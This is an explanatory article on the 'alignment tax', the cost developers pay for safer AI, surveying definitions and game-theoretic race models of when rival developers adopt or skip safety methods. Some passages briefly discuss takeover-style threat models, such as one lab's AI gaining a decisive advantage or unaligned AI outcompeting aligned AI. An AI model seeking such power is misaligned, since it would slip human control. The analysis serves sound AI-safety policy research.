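# The alignment tax and whether AI developers adopt safe methods

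## What an alignment tax is and when it can decide adoption

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by making an AI system safer, compared with the best less safe alternative. Some writers call it a "safety tax". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend, and a safe method is any way of training, testing or deploying a system that lowers the chance of serious harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build AI systems, so one that spends three extra months on testing, or ships a model that refuses more requests, may lose customers to a rival that does neither. Researchers therefore ask how much the size of the tax determines whether developers use safe methods, and how much depends on how close the rivals are, how large the prize is and what the law requires.

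The word "tax" is a metaphor here. markovial and Dakara, who wrote the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), stress that it covers developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. At the lower limit they describe, there is no tax and the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the upper limit, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe system and no system. They expect real cases to fall somewhere in between. A 2022 essay, *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, describes the upper limit as an infinite tax, meaning that the problem has no solution and extra time would not help. Under either description of the upper limit, the developer has no safe product to adopt.

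### Performance, cost and time

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished three ways an AI system can compete with others. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it sooner than the competition or not much later. An alignment tax can make a system less competitive in any of these ways.

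How much each loss matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo's sharpest example assumes that once AI systems pass a certain level of performance, they improve so fast inside a single laboratory that the first project to reach that level gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. One project is building a system that is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build. That project loses because of the delay alone. The example also assumes that the project has no long lead over its rival. A project that started 200 days ahead could take the extra 100 days and still finish first.

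In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI systems gradually take over the world's economic activity across several decades, with no single party in control. Arriving early hardly matters there, and the designs with the best combination of performance and low cost win. In a third, political factions struggle for almost a decade, and the quality of each side's AI advisers matters much more than their price. He offers all three as illustrations, without claiming they are the most likely futures. The same safe method can face a prohibitive tax in one scenario and a small one in another. Kokotajlo guessed, for instance, that training advanced systems to hold human values would be slow to get right but cheap and capable once it worked. Such a method would suit the scenario that lasts decades but, by the same reasoning, fail in the one where 100 days decide the outcome.

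Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the tax in nearly the same way, into lost performance, development expense (researcher time, computing, pay for the people who rate a model's answers) and time to deployment. Leike, who was working on these methods at OpenAI, proposes a way to convert lost performance into money. If the safer model needs T% more computing power when it runs to regain the old score, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, though counting only the extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%.

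Leike's figures for the other two forms come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company tuned with human feedback. He roughly guesses that the tuning cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model. The process took about nine months at first and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike warns against assuming that this improvement will continue, because the same techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

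Machine-learning papers often use the term for performance alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has a typical definition, which in simpler notation reads:

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here S is the model's score on a general set of tests, taken before and after safety training. A fall from 80 points to 78 is a tax of 2 points. Writers on AI races use the term differently. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the tax is the extra computing and time that slow development. A figure for one kind of tax can't be converted into the other, because a two-point drop in test score could come with a delay of a week or a year.

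The formula's baseline is a raw pretrained model, which few customers want. Leike reports that human raters, on average, preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The tax can therefore be negative relative to the raw model even when a rival's less restricted product outsells the safe one. For adoption, the relevant comparison is with the best less safe system a competitor could offer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety, fit with users' preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness must fall.

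In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the alignment tax as a function of how capable the technology has become. He measures safety work and capability work in the same unit, such as dollars, so a 10% tax means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. Some problems have a solution that engineers can find once and then apply at almost no cost, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need new work as the technology grows. The tax also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. The less they tolerate, the higher the tax at any given level of capability.

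### Where the term comes from, and two responses to it

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a safe system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing. Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply more competent. In a 2022 paper, the team behind InstructGPT wrote that it wanted an alignment procedure without such a tax, because a tax gives people a reason to use the more capable unaligned model. Leike then argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers.

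Christiano distinguished two responses, which markovial and Dakara summarise. One is to pay the tax, which means that companies or governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax enough that developers will accept what remains, either by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use.

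Technical and social progress on AI safety each make the other easier. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* roughly estimates that society has a good chance of coping with a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but a poor chance of coping with a tenfold gap. Because growth compounds, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply its owner's share of influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a little unsafe investment would soon outgrow everything else. Raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency is therefore worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, because at 10% efficiency, coordination will probably still fail.

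A tax of a given size can be too high for one company but manageable for a society, so Leike's view that 10% might be prohibitive is compatible with the Arbital essay's view that 10% is probably manageable. Leike is considering a company acting alone in a market where no standard binds its rivals. The essay assumes help from outside the company: informal cooperation among researchers, government action, or a single careful project so far ahead that it can use inefficient methods.

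### When a developer adopts

A simple inequality keeps these pieces apart. It is bookkeeping for the argument and comes from no published model. A developer adopts a safe method when

*tax × competitive sensitivity ≤ own share of the harm averted + extra that customers pay for safety + penalties avoided*

Competitive sensitivity is how much expected payoff a developer loses for each unit it falls behind. Suppose a developer has an expected payoff of 100, the tax is 2%, and adopting the method brings benefits worth 5 in total. If the developer loses 1 unit of payoff for each percentage point it falls behind, the tax lowers its payoff by 2, and it adopts the method. If it loses 10 units per point, the same tax lowers its payoff by 20, and it does not adopt. The threshold is a sensitivity of 2.5. A developer with a sensitivity of 10 would adopt only if researchers cut the tax to 0.5%, or if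 something raised the benefits to 20. Developers have to guess all of these quantities when they decide. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that people learn how large the tax was only in retrospect, but are already thinking about the danger of losing to a faster rival when they choose.

A sensitivity of 10 would require a far steeper contest than the one in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). The paper uses a race model, a mathematical model in which rivals choose between speed and precaution and the order of arrival affects their payoffs. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance, so two equal rivals have a 50% chance each. If one falls back by 2%, its chance drops to about 49.5% and, leaving disasters aside, an expected payoff of 100 drops to 99. That is a sensitivity of 0.5, and adding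 rivals raises it towards 1 but never beyond. The sensitivity would reach about 10 if each developer's chance depended on its performance raised to the twentieth power. The same 2% shortfall would then cut the chance from 50% to about 40%, and the payoff from 100 to 80.

How sensitive real markets are to an alignment tax is an empirical question. Leike mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, but he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Sensitivity to the added expense can be close to zero when a system doesn't compete in a market. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research. If their work would cost 1% of the next model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. Delays would still be harmful, because safety research might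 then fall behind the systems it is meant for.

The right-hand side includes only the developer's own share of the harm averted. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls safety a common good, which leaves developers without a proper incentive to invest in it when the danger is human extinction. Suppose a method would spare the world harm worth 200, of which the developer would bear 1%. The developer then counts a benefit of only 2. At a sensitivity of 10, it may well reject the method if it costs 20, even though the method would avert ten times that much harm. In Jensen and colleagues' model, too, a disaster hurts every player but each player weighs only its own loss.

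Their model can also represent customers who reward safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster depend on a developer's spending on safety and on its performance raised to the power −θ, where θ is the size of the tax. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles its performance without spending more on safety halves those odds. Odds of 9 to 1 would fall to 4.5 to 1, lowering the chance of a safe outcome from 90% to 82%. If θ is zero, better performance doesn't reduce safety, and if θ is negative, it improves safety. Jensen and colleagues think θ could be negative where only safe products sell, and give self-driving cars as an example.

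Each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, so models of this kind look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Two developers that both skip a safe method can be in this kind of equilibrium even if each would prefer that both adopted it, because a developer that adopts it alone falls behind.

People hold four views of adoption, which differ on which term matters most. Some think even a small tax decides the matter when rivals are close, so they emphasize competitive sensitivity. Others think the prize and the shared danger matter more than the tax. They emphasize the payoff, which sets the scale of every loss, and how much of the harm each developer counts as its own. A third group expects safe methods to spread because they are profitable. For them, the decisive term is what customers will pay for safety, or a tax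 below zero (an alignment windfall), in which case the inequality holds at any sensitivity. The fourth group believes that safety adds years to development, or that nobody can yet achieve it however much they spend, and so thinks the tax is so large that the other terms hardly matter.

Penalties are not decisive for any of the four, but each can use a common rule, which is a limit or duty that binds every competing developer. This rule affects the inequality in two ways. It adds a penalty for skipping the safe method, and it restrains all rivals together, so a developer that adopts the method loses less ground to them.

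## The view that even a small tax decides when rivals are close

If the whole prize goes to whoever is slightly ahead, a slight handicap is enough to lose a close contest. Suppose two developers have equally good systems, and one adopts a safe method that makes its system 1% worse. If every customer then chooses the other system, the cautious developer can either drop the method or lose its place to a developer that never used it. Either way, the method falls out of use, and eventually the only safe methods left are those that put a developer at almost no disadvantage.

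Christiano made a version of this argument in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from October 2018, when he worked at OpenAI. Nobody yet knew how to make the most capable AI robustly aligned, and he expected competition to push developers far towards the AI that is most effective at gaining influence. In some sense, he said, competitive pressure is "the only reason there's a problem". He explained that "you can't take it slow because other people aren't taking it slow".

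The pressure Christiano described doesn't require war or even hostility. Most resources are still unclaimed, and faster technological progress brings a larger share of them. A country ten years ahead of another would expand into space first and also end up with more on Earth. If property were perfectly secure, a cautious group could keep what it had and develop AI as slowly as it liked. He also guessed that without any competition the problem might still be about a third as large, because most people want to be richer next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. That guess is hard to reconcile with his stronger phrase, because it implies that some developers would skip an expensive safe method even without rivals.

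Three years later he put more weight on how hard it would be to abstain. He told Daniel Filan, who interviews alignment researchers for the podcast AXRP, that once AI is by far the most efficient way to get work done, people who are worried about it have no easy way to opt out. Holding back some kinds of AI could be expensive, and he expected many developers to reply that if they stopped, "someone else will do it even worse than us". On this reasoning, a cautious developer who steps aside only changes who builds the dangerous system, and the most efficient AI comes from whoever accepts the most risk.

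Kokotajlo describes a more extreme worry, that a hypercompetitive economy of AI systems would eventually strip out anything that doesn't add to efficiency, including art and leisure. He asks whether the same reasoning should make people pessimistic about any plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI. One possible answer is that the tax on an aligned AI could be close to zero, because it could gather resources as aggressively as an unaligned rival and leave humans to decide later how to use them. Keeping humans alive in the meantime would take a very small share of a large economy.

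The argument also affects which research looks useful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano called competitiveness "a key desideratum" for his own work. He thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group more pessimistic than he was, would more readily settle for an AI that does one thing. The interviewers mentioned a test used by people at MIRI, in which an AI must copy a strawberry without causing any serious harm. Christiano would add that the AI should do this as well as anyone else's AI could. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, doesn't require a solution to keep pace with extremely incautious actors, and he is willing to give up some of the benefits of AI for safety. His lower standard makes sense only if something other than a small tax, such as an agreement or a long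 lead, protects the careful developer.

Christiano's own forecast only partly supports the idea that the leader takes everything. In 2018 he expected human-level AI to arrive in a world already full of systems almost as good, leaving its first developer with a "more modest advantage" and little breathing room. This fits the small-tax view's assumption that rivals are close, but if the leader's advantage is modest, a developer that falls slightly behind should lose only slightly. He also guessed that if 10% of powerful AI systems were aligned, people would capture roughly 10% of the value they would get if all were.

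When rivals share the prize in proportion to their strength, small losses can still add up, but slowly. Suppose two developers start at the same size. One grows by 30% a year, and the other uses a safe method that imposes a 2% tax on growth, so it grows by 29.4%. After ten years the safer developer still has 48.8% of their combined size, and after a century it has 38.6%. A small tax can decide which developer wins within a few years only if a narrow lead brings far more than a proportional share of the prize.

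### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a contest, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability *c* at random from between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 1 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.6.

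The winner's safety level, *s*, is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is that team's enmity towards the winner. A disaster gives everyone 0. Teams with an enmity of 0 therefore don't mind who builds the AI, while for those with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, which teams might reach by repeatedly cutting their precautions a little in response to one another. How far they cut depends on what they know about one another.

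**No information.** Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the team gains *ε* × *es*/*µ*. Against this, it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

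$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). With two fully hostile teams and a *µ* of 1, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%.

**Private information.** A team that knows only its own capability *x* can adjust its precautions to it. More capable teams still end up with higher scores, so the team wins if every rival has a lower capability, which happens with probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering *s* slightly lets it overtake rivals who are just above it. Stronger rivals also take more precautions, which bunches the scores together, so a small cut overtakes more of them than it otherwise would. Setting the gain from overtaking equal to the cost of extra risk gives

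$$e(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,\bigl(1 - s'(x)\bigr)$$

where *s′*(*x*) is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. The solution is

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With two fully hostile teams, one with a capability of 1 takes half the possible precautions and one with a capability of 2 or more takes all of them. Weak teams cut the most, so disasters happen when even the best team in the race is weak.

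**Public information.** When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It would then get about *s* − *Δ* from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. It holds back as long as *s* − *Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as saying that *es* is no more than *Δ*. The most safety that the leader can afford is therefore

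$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

again up to 1. A fully hostile leader with a lead of 0.3 takes 30% of the possible precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the top two teams are exactly tied, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. That holds at any enmity above zero, and it is the outcome that the small-tax view fears.

### How small a tax has to be

The model by Armstrong and colleagues includes an alignment tax, though they don't use the word "tax". Full safety lowers a team's score by 1 point, and capabilities range over *µ* points, so the tax is a share *t* = 1/*µ* of the capability range. If *µ* is 10, the tax is 10% of the distance between the weakest and the strongest possible team. The thresholds and risks below are calculated from the paper's formulas, with the tax expressed as *t*.

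- With no information, teams pay the tax in full if *t* is at most 1/(*en*). For fully hostile teams that means a tax of up to 50% if there are two of them and up to 20% if there are five.
- With private information, a team pays in full if its position in the capability range is at least *t* × (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1). At a tax of 10% and full enmity, this covers the top 80% of the range with two teams and the top half with five.
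- With public information, the leader pays in full only if its lead is at least *e* × *t* of the range. At a tax of 10% and full enmity it needs a lead of 10%. A lead of 4% would leave it with 40% of full safety.

The chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is as follows.

| Tax, as a share of the capability range | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
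| 50% | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 50% | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Reducing the tax from 50% to 10% removes nearly all of the risk if teams can't see each other's capabilities. If they can, the lead is smaller than a 10% tax in 19% of races between two teams and 41% of races between five, and about half of those races end in disaster. When capabilities are private and the tax is small, however, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

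In this model, a small tax is therefore decisive only when the lead is smaller than the tax and the teams know it. The main exception is a race with many teams. With twenty fully hostile teams, the highest tax they will accept in full falls to 5%, even if they know nothing about capabilities, and a 10% tax leads to disaster half the time.

Reducing a small tax always lowers the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on what teams know. With private information, the risk falls with the *n*th power of the tax, where *n* is the number of teams, so with two teams, cutting the tax to a tenth cuts the risk to a hundredth. With public information, the risk falls only in proportion to the tax and is roughly half of *n* × *e* × *t*, where *e* is the teams' hostility and *t* is the tax. At a tax of 1%, that risk is 1.0% for two fully hostile teams and 2.5% for five. Any tax above zero leaves some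 risk in such a race, because the gap between the top two teams can always turn out to be smaller than the tax.

Lower enmity helps about as much. With a 10% tax and public information, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 9.7% to 4.9% for two teams and from 22% to 12% for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. They see little hope of changing how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, since that depends mostly on the technology. But they recommend directing research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little, which amounts to lowering the tax.

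In the model, a performance loss that engineers would call small can be a large tax if developers are close in capability. Suppose that the weakest serious developer scores 75 on some test and the strongest scores 85. A safe method that lowers scores by 2 points takes away less than 3% of anyone's score, but the tax is 20% of the 10-point range. Likewise, a loss that looks prohibitive can be a small tax if some developers are far ahead of others.

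### How the result changes with the assumptions

In the 2013 model the slightest lead wins for certain. Jensen and colleagues' model, in which a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, is far gentler. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, built a model that covers a range of races, from very noisy to perfectly sharp. They argue that luck, computing power and the choice of research approach also affect who wins. With two rivals, a developer whose score is *d* points higher than the other's wins with probability

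$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)}$$

The parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described. Emery and colleagues expect a more decisive race if progress comes from scaling up known algorithms with more computing power, and a less decisive one if researchers don't know which algorithms will work.

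A little noise has a large effect on rivals who are exactly tied. Solving Emery and colleagues' equations for two developers with the same, publicly known capability gives *s* = 2/(*me*), up to 1. If the developers are fully hostile, they take every precaution when *m* is 2 or less, but only a tenth of them when *m* is 20. The value of *m* depends partly on the tax, because scores are measured in units of the amount that full safety takes off a developer's score. If researchers found a method that reduced this amount to a tenth, an *m* of 20 would become 2, and the tied developers would go from a tenth of full safety to all of it. If the race has any noise, some tax is small enough that even tied rivals would adopt full safety. Reducing the tax is therefore more valuable than the 2013 model suggests.

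Emery and colleagues also revised the 2013 paper's conclusion about information. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge of capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, and that teams with no such knowledge are the safest. Even in their model, making private capabilities public can help when the tax is large and enmity is low. If full safety lowers a team's capability by the entire capability range and enmity is 0.5, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster with private information and 42% with public information.

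In Emery and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities makes developers compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first, making public information worse than private, only when the race is highly decisive (*m* above 6 in their main example). Complete ignorance is at least as safe as either, but they consider it unrealistic because developers have some idea of how to build strong AI. They think private information is closest to real races.

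The example is a weak test of the small-tax view, because its tax is about 69% of the capability range. At that tax and an enmity of 0.9, the 2013 formulas give almost the same risk for private and public information, about 49.5% each, so it is easy to reverse which one is riskier. At a tax of 10% and full enmity, the formulas give two teams a risk of 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. The example doesn't show how noisy a race would have to be to close that wider gap.

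Developers can also be wrong about their rivals, which neither model accounts for. Emery and colleagues mention the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear bombs. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was unlikely, although Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason for the hurry. According to work by Daniel Ellsberg that they cite, the project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Knowing more about Germany's progress could have justified more caution, but the project's later conduct suggests that developers can keep racing after their rival is gone.

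Christiano thought that accurate knowledge could also help rivals coordinate. He told 80,000 Hours that coordination between the United States and China would be hard if each believed it was ahead in AI, and easy if each believed it was behind. If both knew that the gap was small, neither would lose much by letting its research leak to the other. In the 2013 model, however, a known small gap is the most dangerous situation. The conclusions differ because the model's teams, unlike Christiano's countries, can't make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

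In the models, everyone also knows what precautions achieve. A winner that takes none is certain to cause a disaster, so even a selfish team has a strong reason to take them. Real developers may think that skipping a safe method is only slightly dangerous, which strengthens the small-tax view considerably. Suppose that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster with probability *r*, and that the risk falls steadily to zero as precautions rise to 1. Repeating Armstrong and colleagues' calculation for teams without information then shows that they take full precautions only if *t* is at most *r*/(*en*). If *r* is 10%, the limit for two fully hostile teams is a tax of 5%, compared with 50% when disaster is certain. For five teams, it is 2%.

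The worst outcome in this version is a 10% chance of disaster, but a much smaller tax is enough to cause it. With public information and full enmity, a leader still needs a lead as large as the tax. Teams act on their beliefs about the risk, so a team that wrongly thinks *r* is 10% cuts corners in the same way even if the real danger is several times greater.

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause harm. Emery and colleagues also considered losers whose systems are dangerous, giving the winner's precautions a weight of *γ* and the losers' precautions the remaining weight. They expect *γ* to be close to 1 if one developer makes a sudden discovery, and lower if AI improves gradually and the runner-up's system is nearly as powerful. Over the plausible range, disaster becomes more likely as the losers' weight increases, because losers tend to be less capable teams that cut more corners,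 and because each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. With two fully hostile teams, no information and a perfectly sharp race, equal weights lower the highest tax at which the teams take full precautions from 50% to 25% of the range, and raise the chance of disaster at a tax of 50% from zero to 50%.

This makes Christiano's gradual scenario less reassuring. When many developers have systems of similar power, each loses less by accepting a small tax because no single developer wins everything. But a careless runner-up is then also powerful enough to do serious damage, so a careful developer's precautions protect the world less than they would in a race with one winner.

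Teams in both models choose their precautions only once and all at the same time, so they can't slow down after a rival does, punish a rival that cuts corners or catch up with the next generation of systems. Emery and colleagues point out that their model can't show how behaviour changes during a race. They cite an earlier study in which developers who were behind but couldn't see their rivals' progress made more effort than those who knew they were behind. Other researchers have modelled races with repeated moves, and economic models from 2026 give more weight to the size of the prize and the shared danger.

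This view also leaves out agreements and voluntary delays, and Christiano expects some of both. In a December 2022 debate with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano predicted that 5 to 50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern to delay AI by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one or two years in a typical scenario that ends badly. Alfour, who believed that developers were in a race to the bottom, expected 1 to 5% of investment to go to alignment. He was more worried that the money wouldn't reach useful work, because funders find it hard to tell which alignment research is good. Neither expected competition to eliminate all spending on safety.

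Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that people might decline to build AI that would destroy everything they value, even if researchers never found a competitive way to align it. In the 2018 interview he also described an agreement in which every developer commits to the same standard of safety. He was pessimistic about any serious agreement that relied on trust alone, because one company can hardly prove to another that it is keeping its promise without revealing enough of its research for the other to copy it.

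## The view that the prize and the shared danger matter more than the tax

The 2013 race model holds constant both the value of winning and the damage from a disaster. If either changes, a developer may accept a tax that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose two companies each own a business worth 100, and the first to build a very capable AI also wins a prize. A disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening, would leave both with nothing. If one company adopts a safe method, the chance of disaster drops to 9%, but the company's chance of winning drops from 50% to 48%. With a prize of 20, the method raises the company's expected payoff from 99 to 99.7, so the company adopts it. With a prize of 200, the method lowers the payoff from 180 to 178.4, so the company refuses. The tax is two percentage points of winning chance in both cases, but the company refuses once the prize exceeds about 76.

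The more danger the method removes, the more reason a company has to adopt it. If the method cut the chance of disaster to 7%, the company would adopt it even with a prize of 200, because its payoff would rise to 182.3. It also matters that the companies share the danger. If both adopted the original method, their odds would stay even, the chance of disaster would drop to 8%, and each company's expected payoff would rise from 180 to 184. But neither will adopt it alone, and if both had adopted it, either could raise its own payoff to 185.6 by dropping it.

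Three economic models from 2026 describe how the prize and the shared danger affect such choices. They represent the tax mainly as lost time.

### When two developers will slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two developers that see each other's progress and can at any moment choose a new speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research that neither developer controls raises a safety threshold at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable system stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

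The alignment tax in this model is 1 − *g*, the share of speed that a developer gives up by pacing. If *g* is 0.6, safe development is 40% slower. A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*. Each developer's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β* when both race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) when both pace.

A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today, where *r* is the rate at which developers discount the future. Pacing forever is therefore worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). A constant hazard *λ* (the rate at which a disaster occurs) lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)). Pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

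$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the growth that each developer gives up when both pace. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and *g* is 0.6, each developer gives up 4% a year. Both are then better off pacing if racing brings a hazard of at least 4% a year. In a more lucrative market, where racing makes profits grow by 20% a year, the hazard would have to be at least 8%, although the tax is still 40%. If the hazard increases as developers get further above the threshold, *λ* becomes an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

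Even if both would gain from pacing, they may still race. Suppose *α* is 15% and *β* is 5%. Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows to the pace of safety research gives up 40% of its own 15% growth, or 6% a year. The rival's progress costs it 5% a year whatever it does. So it slows down only if the hazard is above 6%. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs that match this reasoning:

- Below an effective hazard of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 4%, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
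- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, here 6%, both are equilibria.
- Above 6%, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In the middle range, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a developer is slightly ahead of its rival and its system is exactly at the threshold. If it slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. If it races at once, its payoff is 0.3448, about 1.5% more, which is enough to make racing the better choice. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, slowing down is better.

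The developers can hold each other to the pace by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up, but the threat works only if they notice quickly enough. Real developers use new models internally before they release them. A second version of the paper's model therefore adds a fixed lag before capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous, during which a developer that speeds up can build a lead unseen. The longest lag at which pacing still holds depends on the hazard. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15%, the paper's formula allows a lag of about seven months if the hazard is 4.1% a year, fourteen months if it is 4.2% and more than seven years if it is 5%. From 6% upwards, pacing holds at any lag. Secrecy is therefore most likely to undermine pacing when developers only slightly prefer it to racing.

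In the model, developers lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted some of society's losses. Pacing must also begin near the threshold. If safety research is already far behind, the leader would give up too much growth and face too much danger by waiting for it to catch up, so the leader keeps racing.

### What a developer demands for a month of delay

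Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month of delay must reduce danger before a developer will accept the delay. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research. Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each level of capability, but it also adds months spent with dangerous systems. In the main scenario, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the total danger.

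Suppose one developer finishes a month earlier, which adds an amount *V* to the hazard its system accumulates over the whole period. Its system accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the industry's total rises by *V*/*N*. Anything beyond the developer's own stake is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from its speed that falls on others. The developer therefore compares a cost of *V*/*N* with two gains:

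- It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*.
- It has a better chance at the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much an early arrival matters. Among *N* equal developers, this raises its chance of winning by about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². If the prize makes up a share *π* of everything the industry has at stake, the better chance is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of the developer's own stake.

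Setting the cost equal to the two gains and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

If a rule sets the same research share for all developers, they finish at the same time and nobody's odds change. The industry then weighs all of *V* against the discount rate, so the hurdle is only *r*.

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. With this *κ*, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize. *Nr* is 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, which is 33 times lower. These percentages refer to hazard added up over the whole period. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, which a month's delay has to reduce by 0.083 to meet the 8.3%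 hurdle.

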